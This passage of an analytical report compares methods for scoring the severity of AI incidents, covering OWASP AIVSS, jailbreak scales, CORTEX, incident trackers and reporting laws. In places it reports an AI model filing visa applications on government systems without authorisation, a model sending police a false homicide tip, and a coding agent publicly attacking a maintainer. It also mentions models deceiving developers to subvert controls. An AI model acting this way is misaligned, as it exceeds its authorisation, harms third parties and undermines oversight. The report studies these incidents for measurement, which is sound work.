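| Critical systems | 6.9 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
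| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

CVSS alone spreads the ten flaws across all four severity bands. Version 0.8 of OWASP's system puts seven in Critical and three in High, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, so the seven Critical flaws rank equally. The ten are meant to be the core risks of AI agents, and the examples assume weak safeguards, so scores for ordinary flaws may vary more.

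The agent's features barely change the CVSS order in OWASP's own examples, although OWASP also warns that they can "significantly reshuffle" it. They only separate the two flaws that tied at 9.4 and reverse the order of cascading failures and identity impersonation.

### What changed after version 0.5

OWASP's version 0.5 used a simple average:

AIVSS = (CVSS + sum of the ten ratings) / 2 × threat multiplier

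In the supply-chain example, an attacker hides code in a popular software library, and the code takes over the computer as soon as the agent starts. The flaw scores 9.3 under CVSS, which is Critical. The ten ratings add up to only 1.0, so the final score is (9.3 + 1.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 5.0, which lowers the severity to Medium.

OWASP defended the result at the time, arguing that this was an ordinary software attack that the agent's abilities did little to amplify. That justifies not raising the score, but it doesn't justify cutting it nearly in half, since a complete takeover of the computer is just as serious when the agent running on it is simple. The average let an agent's simplicity offset a severe flaw, and the new formula prevents this. With the old rating of 1.0, the new formula gives 9.4.

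The remaining 0.3 points arose because OWASP rated almost the same attack again and raised the sum of its ten ratings from 1.0 to 6.5. Across the ten examples, the average sum rose from 5.55 to 7.65. OWASP had replaced one feature, goal-driven planning, with control through ordinary language, but that explains none of the change for the supply chain example, which rates 0 on both. If one project's ratings can change by 5.5 points on a ten-point scale between versions, two companies scoring their own agents could easily disagree by as much.

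The scores in version 0.5 aren't evidence for its formula either. OWASP "adjusted" the sums "to align with the specified risk ranking", so the ranking was an input to the ratings.

### Safeguards that turn a 10 into Medium

The mitigation factor applies to the whole score, including the CVSS part. A rating of strong safeguards reduces a score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with that rating can score above Medium. Partial safeguards cap the score at 8.3, which rules out Critical. In the tool-misuse example, the judgement about safeguards can remove 3.3 points, more than the 0.5 points added by the ten ratings of the agent's features.

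OWASP counts safeguards as strong only if they are validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions. It describes 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. Still, OWASP recommends using the scores to help decide how much review a system needs before release, which gives a team in a hurry an incentive to rate its own safeguards generously.

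An incident score shouldn't include a factor for how strong the safeguards looked. If safeguards reduced the harm, the harm ratings are already lower, and if they failed, their apparent strength didn't help the victims. The threat multiplier has a similar problem because it measures how likely an attack is, and after a real attack it is always 1. Without a known method of attack, goal manipulation would score 4.7 instead of 7.1.

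OWASP warns that "AIVSS scores are not interval data", so the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average scores across flaws because the result has "no meaningful interpretation". The warning is correct, but the AIVSS formula itself averages ten ordinal ratings. OWASP also tells users to ignore the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because the second pair falls on either side of a band boundary. If the decimals are too imprecise to rank two Critical flaws, they are also too imprecise to separate a 6.8 from a 7.2. The decision trees that OWASP is developing from SSVC may suit ordinal ratings better.

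AIVSS also assesses damage the way CVSS does. In the critical-systems example, malware feeds false readings to an agent at a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water supply. This incident scores 9.2, below the 9.7 for an agent that kept an administrator's login details from an earlier session. Neither score depends on how many people went without water or fell ill.

### Scales for jailbreaks

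Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in 2026. An assessor rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools (capability gain), how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The sum of the four ratings determines a level from 0 (Informational) to 4 (Critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, whereas the AIVSS formula has no comparable rule.

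Adding the ratings is easier to defend here than in most scores, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each point on an axis also multiplies the danger, the points behave like logarithms, so adding them combines them correctly. This reading fits the breadth score of 0 for a technique that works on only one vulnerability, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. It also explains why a zero capability gain needs its own rule, since zero has no logarithm. But the reading only works if one point multiplies the danger by about the same amount on every axis, which someone would have to check.

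In any additive system, a powerful jailbreak that is narrow and secret can tie with a weak one that is broad and public. Anthropic deals with this by treating the calculated level as a minimum that assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. This override is looser than "any level 5 is Critical" because it depends on the assessor's judgement.

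The scale also measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021 this would have been a serious finding, assuming no other tool could do it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gets level 0. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it would be wrong for scoring incidents, because 200 deaths must not count for less just because similar accidents have become common.

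The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own CVSS-style scale. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria sound much like three of Anthropic's four axes.

### CORTEX and its 1,200 incidents

CORTEX covers a much wider range of failures than security flaws. Muhammad and colleagues used more than 1,200 cases, mainly from the AI Incident Database, to define 29 groups of vulnerability, from corrupted inputs to harms that appear after release. Each group gets a score in five layers:

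1. Likelihood times impact, adjusted by an exponential function that is meant to reflect aversion to risk.
2. Modifiers for context and regulation, such as the system's category under the EU AI Act.
3. A modifier for technical exposure, which includes changes in performance over time and how easily people can trace the system's decisions.
4. Modifiers for the place of use and for the risk that remains after safeguards.
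5. Bayesian aggregation, which combines uncertain estimates, and a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with varied inputs to see how far the score moves.

The core of the score is therefore a product, and adjustable weights control how much each modifier contributes.

Multiplying likelihood by impact lets a low likelihood offset an extreme impact. On scales from 1 to 5, a very unlikely catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a moderate failure with a moderate likelihood scores 3 × 3 = 9. An exponential function can correct this only if it is applied to impact before the multiplication. If each impact level is worth ten times the one below it, the catastrophe scores 1 × 100,000 = 100,000 and the moderate failure 3 × 1,000 = 3,000. Applying the function to the product instead would still rank the moderate failure higher, because an increasing function preserves order.

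The curve also has to get steeper as harm increases. The standard risk-averse curve for gains flattens towards the top, since a cautious person values the second million less than the first. Applying that curve to harm would shrink the difference between a serious failure and a catastrophe.

Several layers, including likelihood and regulatory category, should not affect the severity score of an incident that has already happened. For example, the lorry crash (D) killed three people whether or not the law classes driverless lorries as high-risk.

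Starting from real incidents gives some assurance that the 29 groups describe failures that actually happen, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. Muhammad and colleagues complain that designers can't tell whether a chatbot that makes things up is more dangerous than a recommendation system whose performance drifts. Counting reports of each in a database wouldn't settle this, because report counts alone don't measure risk. To validate the scores, somebody would have to compare them with independent judgements of severity or with later losses.

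The simulation has a similar limit. It can show that a score is fragile, for instance if a small change in one input moves it from Medium to Critical. But every run uses the same formula, so if the formula scores catastrophes too low, every run will too.

### PointGuard's weighted sum

PointGuard AI, a security company, uses its index to score the cases in its own public tracker of AI security incidents. An assessor rates five metrics from 0 to 10, and the formula is

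score = 0.25 × criticality + 0.20 × propagation + 0.15 × exploitability + 0.15 × supply chain + 0.25 × business impact

Criticality measures how important and sensitive the affected systems and data are. Propagation measures how easily the problem spreads, and exploitability measures how far the threat has moved from theory to active attacks. Supply chain measures how much the problem depends on outside suppliers. Business impact covers the operational, financial, regulatory and reputational harm done by the time of the report.

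The maximum score of 10 on a metric adds 2.5 points to the total for criticality or business impact, 2.0 for propagation, and 1.5 for exploitability or supply chain. An incident with a 3 on every metric scores 3.0, so it outranks any incident with a 10 on one metric and zeros on the other four.

PointGuard says the index emphasises observed evidence over hypothetical worst cases, but only business impact measures harm that has already happened. If the hospital network had built the dosing system behind the hospital deaths (A) itself, an assessor might give 10 for criticality, 5 for propagation, 0 for exploitability because there was no attacker, 0 for supply chain and 10 for business impact. The score would be 2.5 + 1.0 + 2.5 = 6.0. A near miss could score higher. If attackers used a flaw in a supplier's software to get into a bank's AI agents, and staff stopped them before they did any damage,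 the incident could get 10 on every metric except business impact, which would be 0, for a score of 7.5.

No choice of ratings for the other three metrics can reverse that order. An accident with no attacker and no outside supplier loses 3.0 points, so it can't score more than 7.0 however many people it kills. The definition of business impact doesn't mention deaths or injuries, so they count only through their consequences for the business, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

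The index can still be useful to its intended customers. A security team can do more about attackers in a supplier's software than about a dosing error that has already happened, so it may be right to look at the bank first. But the scores rank priorities for security work, and people who see "7.5 out of 10" next to "6.0 out of 10" will probably think they compare harm. Singh's dominant-harm rule, which is also for AI security incidents, avoids the worst of this problem by starting from the most serious harm.

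### The MIT tracker's 13 separate ratings

MIT's tracker rates only the harm. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident from Negligible to Catastrophic in 13 categories of harm. Ten of these come from an earlier taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and include physical harm, property damage, financial loss and human rights violations. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

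The harm taxonomy keeps these ratings separate, so a Catastrophic rating for physical harm stays visible whatever the other 12 ratings are. This is the safest choice for many purposes. For example, a reader who wants to know which AI failures have killed people can look at just one category.

An incident with several harms appears in several categories, so the counts overlap. If the tracker held only the five example incidents and treated every rating above 0 as more than Negligible, it would show four cases of physical harm, four of financial harm, two of harm to rights and privacy, and one of psychological harm, for a total of 11 entries. The home assistant (B) accounts for four of them and the hospital deaths for one. Anyone who adds up the categories is therefore unintentionally using a sum that ignores severity. Counting each incident once, under its highest level, avoids this. This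 is the maximum rule, and it would put the hospital deaths and the pension loss (E) in Catastrophic.

Averaging the 13 ratings would be a mistake because it can rank a catastrophic incident below a much milder one. If the levels are numbered from 0 for Negligible to 4 for Catastrophic, an incident with one Catastrophic rating and 12 Negligible ones averages 4/13, or 0.31. An incident rated one level above Negligible in five categories and Negligible in the other eight averages 5/13, or 0.38.

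A level ratio could fix this, but it would have to be larger for 13 categories than for four. With equal weights, the ratio must be above 2.35 for a single Catastrophic harm to outrank an incident at level 1 in every category, because the three steps from level 1 to level 4 must together multiply the score by more than 13. Negligible has to count as zero, as level 0 did, because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

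The tracker rates one incident at a time, so, as MIT points out, it misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as people losing work to AI. Each event may be too small to report as an incident, and even if someone reported it, a scale for single incidents would rate it Negligible.

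## Scoring repeated harms, near misses and possible future incidents

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents can miss harms that build up over many events, as the MIT tracker does. Each such law is also an aggregation rule with only two possible results, reportable or not reportable.

### Reporting laws as aggregation rules

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both work like the maximum rule, since one sufficiently bad harm is enough. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. SB 53 covers frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Its main harm threshold is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion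 of property damage, in a single incident.

DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, instead counts how many thresholds an incident crosses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration over 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and a financial impact above €100,000. An incident that affects a critical service normally has to cross two thresholds to count as major, although malicious access to the firm's systems can be enough.

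DORA has applied since January 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. The AI Act's dates are less settled. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that the EU adopted a regulation on 8 July 2026 to simplify the Act's implementation. Companies therefore need to check the amended text for when each duty begins.

Leaving aside whether each law covers the AI system in question, the five example incidents come out like this:

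| Incident | AI Act definition | SB 53 harm threshold | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (hospital deaths) | Met | Met | Not a financial firm |
| B (home assistant) | Only if the shared recordings breach rights obligations | Not met | Not a financial firm |
| C (benefits stopped) | Probably met | Depends how many people became seriously ill | Not a financial firm |
| D (lorry crash) | Met | Not met | Not a financial firm |
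| E (pension loss) | Depends whether lost savings are harm to property | Depends on the same question | Probably met |

The laws that cover an incident only if it meets at least one of their conditions miss incidents that do moderate harm of several kinds. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but falls below both of SB 53's numerical thresholds.

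A counting rule has the opposite weakness, because it can miss an incident that is extreme on only one measure. Suppose the trading agent in E had lost the $40 billion in one night, for one large client in one country. The loss would be hundreds of thousands of times DORA's financial threshold, but the incident would cross only that one. E itself affects far more savers, so it should qualify. A designer who copies the counting rule could add an override for extreme losses.

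Some thresholds are also easier to check than others. To apply the AI Act's rights condition, a developer must list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easier to check but leave out many less severe incidents. Gomez and colleagues prefer DORA's approach of several moderate, measurable thresholds. New York's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, also requires reporting processes. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that such efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing AI incidents.

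### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested a framework of their own, which decides whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to immediate escalation.
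4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If disaster was narrowly averted, does the failure also threaten other systems or countries?

Level 4 harm that spreads across borders leads to escalation. A revealing near miss leads to an alert, and so does an incident that matters to other countries but is not severe enough to escalate. The assessor discards the rest.

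The team applied these questions to ten incidents, asking at which step the framework would have reacted and on what evidence, and then changed some of the facts. Five incidents led to escalation: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, and propaganda planted in AI training data. Two led to alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The framework discarded the other three: an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, a case of military targeting, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

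The framework's designers also judged how well it worked, and they had no independent list of right answers. The ten outcomes are therefore weak evidence of its accuracy, and the places where it worked poorly are more informative.

Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. In the case involving psychological harm, OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached level 4 in any category when the team applied the scale's written descriptions. The framework cannot combine categories, so both cases would have failed a test that required level 4. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping related events under question 4 solved this problem, because the groups then passed the severity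 test.

Those two findings are hard to reconcile, because a group that stays at level 3 in every category can't pass a test for level 4. Presumably the assessors judged the combined harm to be worse than the written descriptions allowed. They estimate that a single deepfake might rate 2 or 3, while millions together reach 4 or 5.

Even so, these two cases are the best evidence from real AI incidents against using the worst rating alone. Their ratings look like those of the benefits case (C), with several 3s and nothing higher, yet regulators treated the harm as severe. A decision table with a row for "at least three 3s" would have caught them, and better level descriptions might have too. The scale had no suitable descriptions for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, so the ratings may be partly at fault as well as the rule, and two cases are too few to tell how much each contributed.

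### Choosing what to score

The same harm can get very different scores depending on how somebody divides it into incidents. Suppose the benefits agency in C reports its failure as ten regional incidents, each a tenth of the size. With a level ratio of 10, each regional incident is one level lower, at (2, 2, 2, 0):

| Rule | One national incident | Ten regional incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 2 each |
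| Equal-weight average | 2.25 | 1.5 each, 15 in total |
| Sum of amounts | 3,000 | 300 each, 3,000 in total |

An agency could get below a reporting threshold by splitting the failure up, and a monthly total of averages would rise more than sixfold with no additional harm. Only the sum of amounts is the same either way. Anyone who uses another rule needs to decide on the unit before scoring.

It makes sense to score a failure as a single event when it does its damage in a limited time. Several events with the same cause are better scored as a cluster, because fixing the cause would stop them all. Gomez and colleagues group events that share a technical, capability or contextual cause within a set period. DORA also requires financial firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause.

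A cluster's level follows from the amounts. For n equally severe events, it is

pooled level = level of one event + log(n) / log(level ratio)

Assessors can use this formula to check quickly whether the individual ratings are sensible. If each deepfake is a level 2 and the level ratio is 10, a hundred of them equal one level 4 and a thousand equal one level 5. At its peak, Grok's output would have reached level 4 within a minute and level 5, the level of 200 hospital deaths, within nine minutes, which hardly anyone would accept. The mistake is rating a harm to one person at the same level as B's minor burns and repair bills, which affected a whole group of customers. An assessor should either rate single images far lower on the incident scale or estimate the harm per victim and multiply.

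Courts occasionally put a monetary value on the harm to one victim. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. At that rate, the same breach affecting a million people would amount to €400 million. The figure may not suit other privacy harms, but a per-person amount like this can replace a guess about the total.

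Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call these standing conditions, and include psychological harm from chatbots among them. An alert triggered by the mere presence of such harm is useless because it would never stop, while one that requires a separate incident may never go off. They propose borrowing a method from banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal baseline and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For chatbots, the trigger could be a sudden rise in the share of affected users, a sustained increase, or a fixed limit for one kind of harm. The fixed limit seems essential both for comparing companies and for judging a single company's record, because a very high but steady rate would never count as a rise.

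The baseline also needs care, because OpenAI's figure of 500,000 is a count of users who show certain signs, and some of them would have shown those signs without a chatbot.

Companies would also need common definitions. Anthropic measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000, with a rising trend between late 2024 and late 2025. This measure overlaps with what OpenAI measured but isn't the same, so nobody can add the two figures together.

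### Counting each harm once

Clusters make it easy to count the same harm twice. In the stress test, entry 968 of the AI Incident Database belongs to both the Russian influence campaign and the case of planted training data. Scoring the two cases separately causes no problem when deciding whether each needs a response, but a yearly total of the ten cases would include that entry's harm twice.

The simplest safeguard against double counting is to record, before scoring incidents, who lost what and when. Each loss then belongs to only one record. When an assessor groups incidents into a cluster, the cluster's score replaces its members' scores in any total. Each person should also count as only one victim, so a woman who appears in 40 deepfakes is one victim with a worse injury.

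Adjusting for vulnerable victims can also cause double counting. Gomez and colleagues want severity scales to reflect who suffers the harm, because a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. That makes sense, but if a scheme like MIT's already has a category for child sexual exploitation, adding a multiplier for child victims could count their age twice.

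### Realised and potential harm

The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed during testing show why near misses need two scores. A State Department official said that the model had submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and that nobody had compromised the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several types of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, Anthropic judges that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House's task force on advanced AI, however, described "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, and said that reporting such incidents was not optional.

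These descriptions are compatible, because the behaviour caused little harm but could still be a warning, and a single number can't show both facts.

Potential harm is harder to rate than realised harm because it depends on what the assessor imagines going differently. If the department had processed the 20 applications, the result might have been some false records and wasted hours. If the model had filed 20,000 complete ones, the result would have been much worse. One way to keep potential scores comparable is to remove only the barrier that prevented the harm and leave every other fact alone. On that basis, the visa applications might rate a 1:

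| Event | Realised level | Potential level |
|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | 0 | 1 |
| Exposed Moltbook database | 2 to 3 | 4 to 5 |
| D, if the lorry had narrowly missed everyone and everything | 0 | 4 |
| D, as it happened | 4 | 4 |

The Moltbook ratings come from Gomez and colleagues, and the others are illustrative. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Attackers could have done far more damage with the same data.

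Averaging the two columns would give the lorry's near miss a 2, the same as the home assistant's actual burns and repair bills. Taking the higher score would give it the same score as three deaths. If the two scores are kept separate, the realised score can go into totals of harm, and the potential score can help people decide which failures to investigate.

The US agencies use "control incident" to mean that a model broke its operator's controls. As Hoefer notes, their guidance excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a document that the model reads. A separate yes-or-no field can record whether an event was a control incident without changing either severity score.

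Some events are dangerous enough to act on before harm occurs. The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report a single case of smallpox, and question 3 of the stress-tested framework works the same way. Gomez and colleagues think this approach is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For instance, an AI developer might see its model help someone with a weapon but not see what that person does next. In their reading, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls is the only SB 53 trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm.

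### Averaging harm over possible outcomes

For a possible incident, the assessor has to combine outcomes that may never happen. The order of the steps matters, so the assessor first converts the severity levels to amounts, then averages the amounts, and only then converts the result back to a level.

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a level 5 harm and otherwise causes none. Averaging the levels gives 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which looks milder than a certain level 1. But with a level ratio of 10, a level 5 is worth 100,000, so the expected harm is 10,000. That is the same as a certain level 4. For one possible harm, the shortcut is

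equivalent level = level + log(probability) / log(level ratio)

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so uncertainty lowers the level. At a ratio of 10, each tenfold drop in probability removes one level. The same 10% chance is equivalent to level 2.9 at a ratio of 3 and level 1.7 at a ratio of 2. The ratio therefore matters more here than it did for ranking the five completed incidents, whose order is the same at every ratio above 2.88.

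When there are several possible outcomes, the rarest can make up most of the expected harm. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of causing a level 1 harm, a 9% chance of a level 3 and a 1% chance of a level 5. If level 1 counts as 10 units and each level is ten times the one below, the expected harm is 9 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,099 units, or about level 3.0. The 1% outcome accounts for 91% of that total. If its true probability is 0.1%, the total falls to about 200, or level 2.3. A forecast should therefore show the probability of each level next to the average, so that readers can see which estimate the average depends on most.

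The average also assumes that people are neutral about risk. A more cautious assessor would need a utility function in place of the amounts.

### Expected risk and severity-first readings of the AI Act

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't say how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues compare several readings. Under an expected-risk reading, the assessor multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds the results. Under a severity-first reading, the assessor sets a minimum severity and estimates probabilities only for systems that reach it. Under a probability-first reading, the assessor starts with a minimum probability instead, which can select different systems.

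Suppose one system has a 0.1% chance of causing a level 5 harm and another is certain to cause a level 3 harm. At a level ratio of 10, their expected harms are 100 and 1,000, so the second looks ten times worse. A severity-first regulator that only considers possible harms of level 4 or above would examine the first system and set the second aside.

Gasiola and colleagues object that expected risk can classify a rare but extreme harm as minimal. As with CORTEX, how often this happens depends on the severity numbers. In the example, the first system scores higher than the second if the level ratio is above about 32.

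Their legal argument for severity-first is stronger. The Act bans some practices largely because they severely interfere with rights, such as most police use of live facial recognition in public places. It lists other uses as high-risk and then lets providers argue that a particular system poses no significant risk, so probability is considered after severity. But the Act also makes exceptions for useful purposes, such as emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues therefore combine severity-first with a balancing test that weighs the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost. This is an interpretation, and the Commission has not published a calculation method that would settle the matter.

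A severity-first test can miss harms that accumulate, just as the per-category test missed the deepfakes. The result can depend on whether the assessor estimates the probability of harm in one conversation or in a year of them. If one conversation in a million causes a certain harm, the risk of any one conversation seems negligible. With 10 million conversations a year, at least one such harm is almost certain, and the expected number is ten. A severity-first regulator should multiply the expected number by the harm in each case before applying the minimum, which avoids having to choose between the two probabilities.

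Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", where companies choose whichever interpretation gives them the lowest risk. A company that assigns zero probability to harms it has never observed has a reason to collect little data. Reporting an upper limit on the probability of harm removes some of that incentive, because the limit is higher when there are fewer tests. If 1,000 independent trials produce no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.3%. If 100 trials produce no harm, it is about 3%.

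### Severity thresholds in forecasting questions

A forecasting question needs a threshold that other people can check years later. "Will a Critical AI incident happen before 2030?" lacks one unless the writer also specifies who assigns the severity band and under which version of the rules. Relying on a public tracker doesn't fully solve this. MIT's taxonomy has 13 categories of harm, but a June 2026 export of its tracker has 10, each with three separate severity ratings. The answer to a question about "a level 5 in the MIT tracker" could depend on the export and the column.

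Deaths and money are easier to check if the question is specific enough. For example, it could be worded: "Before 1 January 2030, will a single AI incident kill at least 100 people within 30 days, according to an official investigation published by the end of 2031?" This specifies the unit, the harm, the period and the evidence. Whoever writes the question still has to define "single", because a hundred separate deaths from one faulty medical model could count as one incident or a hundred, and say whether AI must be the main cause or only a contributing one.

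A forecasting question with thresholds for several kinds of harm needs to specify whether all of them must be met, whether any one is enough, or how amounts of one harm convert into another. The Metaculus and Manifold questions about AI disasters differ on this point. Near misses need a separate question, because a question about harm should not resolve as yes when harm only almost happened.

Asking forecasters about several severity thresholds gives much more information than asking about one. Suppose they put the chance that the worst incident of the year reaches at least level 3 at 30%, at least level 4 at 10%, and level 5 at 2%. Subtracting gives a 20% chance of exactly level 3, 8% of exactly level 4, and 2% of level 5. At a level ratio of 10, the expected harm from these outcomes is 200 + 800 + 2,000 = 3,000, equivalent to about level 3.5, not counting milder incidents. Levels 4 and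 5 account for 2,800 of that total, which a single question about level 3 would not have shown.

### Comparing many incidents at once

Adding up amounts of harm requires a ratio between severity levels, but many databases contain only ordinal ratings, which don't provide one. Two related studies try to summarise such ratings without choosing a ratio.

*AI Harmonics* uses 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024 of cases from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation records a kind of harm and a group of people affected. The study ranks nine groups from least severe (artists) to most severe (the general public), but describes this order as only illustrative. For each kind of harm, it plots the cumulative share of annotations against the rank of the group. The area under this curve is the score, called AIH.

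Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73, while financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51. These scores reflect who was harmed, not how badly. Political and economic harm comes first because it mostly affects the groups ranked highest. Small random changes to the order of the groups barely affected the ranking of harms, but a complete reordering can move the political and economic score from 0.13 to 0.86. The ranking therefore depends on the broad assumption that harm to the public is worse than harm to artists or workers.

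The area also simplifies to

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / number of ranks

This makes AIH an average of ordinal ranks. Averaging treats the steps between ranks as equal, although *AI Harmonics* presents the measure as needing only their order. On a scale from 0 to 5, a kind of harm with every incident at level 2 gets an AIH of 0.42, while one with 80% of incidents at level 1 and 20% at level 5 gets 0.38. The second kind scores lower even though a fifth of its incidents are catastrophic and all of the first kind's are mild. The equal-weight average of A and B fails in the same way.

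*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies AIH directly to severity ratings. It uses 1,498 incidents from the June 2026 export of the MIT tracker, which rates each incident for ten kinds of harm across three pathways (direct, indirect, and inferred from the description), giving 44,940 ratings.

Giudici and colleagues then look at all three pathways together. Economists use the Lorenz curve to show how unequally people share income, and the Gini index to express that inequality as one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once. For each kind of harm, Giudici and colleagues count the incidents at levels 1 to 5 in each pathway, giving a table of five rows and three columns. They plot every possible combination of rows as a point, and the zonoid is the smallest convex solid that contains all the points. Their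 multidimensional Gini indices measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five levels.

The table shows the direct AIH and one of those indices, the relative distance-Gini. The average rating follows from the AIH formula.

| Kind of harm | Direct AIH | Average direct rating | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 0.370 |
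| Privacy | 0.311 | 1.37 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 1.33 | 0.387 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 1.14 | 0.420 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Property | 0.260 | 1.06 | 0.450 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 1.01 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The two rankings are almost exact opposites. Environmental harm has the highest concentration because nearly every incident has an environmental rating of 1. The index would be just as high if those incidents were all rated 5 instead. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, but still suggest that these categories may deserve closer attention when people set priorities. The data give little support for that. Level 1 probably corresponds to MIT's Negligible, in which case the index mostly shows that few AI incidents harm the environment.

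Extreme incidents also have little effect on the average rating. Ten incidents have a direct financial rating of 5, while 1,166 have a rating of 1. Lowering all ten catastrophes to a rating of 1 would reduce the average by less than 0.03.

Neither study compares time periods, and neither measure alone would be a good way to do so. Both measures use the proportions of incidents at each level, so ten incidents and a thousand with the same mix get the same AIH. Adding 90 level 1 incidents to a month with ten at level 5 would lower its AIH from 0.92 to 0.32, although the total harm would be greater.

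Counting the incidents at or above each level is safer:

| Incidents at or above | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 40 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| June | 55 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| July | 90 | 30 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

In these invented figures, June is at least as high as May in every column, so it had more recorded harm whatever the level ratio. July has more mild incidents than June but fewer severe ones, so which of the two is worse depends on the ratio. July is worse at a ratio of 2, and June is far worse at a ratio of 10.

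Monthly counts can also change after the month ends. In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Counting incidents by date of occurrence would have left the tip out of July's total until autumn, while counting by date of disclosure would put it in October. To compare two months fairly, an analyst can limit each count to incidents that came to light within, say, 90 days of the month's end.

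## Testing a score before relying on it

Severity counts and forecasts depend on the ratings and on the rule that combines them. Designers can test both before anyone relies on the score:

1. Write down pairs of incidents whose order people already agree on, before choosing a formula.
2. Run the formula on those pairs, and reject it if it gets a clear case wrong.
3. Vary the weights, the level ratio and the ratings within their plausible ranges.
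4. Report how often each order or band changes.
5. Publish the ratings beside the score.

### Agreeing on pairs before choosing a formula

People have to judge the pairs of incidents before they see the formula's ranking, because those who have seen it can usually find reasons to agree with it. Several people should judge the pairs independently, for instance with the pairwise method from NIST's test of CVSS. The designers should then keep only the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Twenty or thirty pairs may be enough if they include hard cases, such as one extreme harm against several mild ones.

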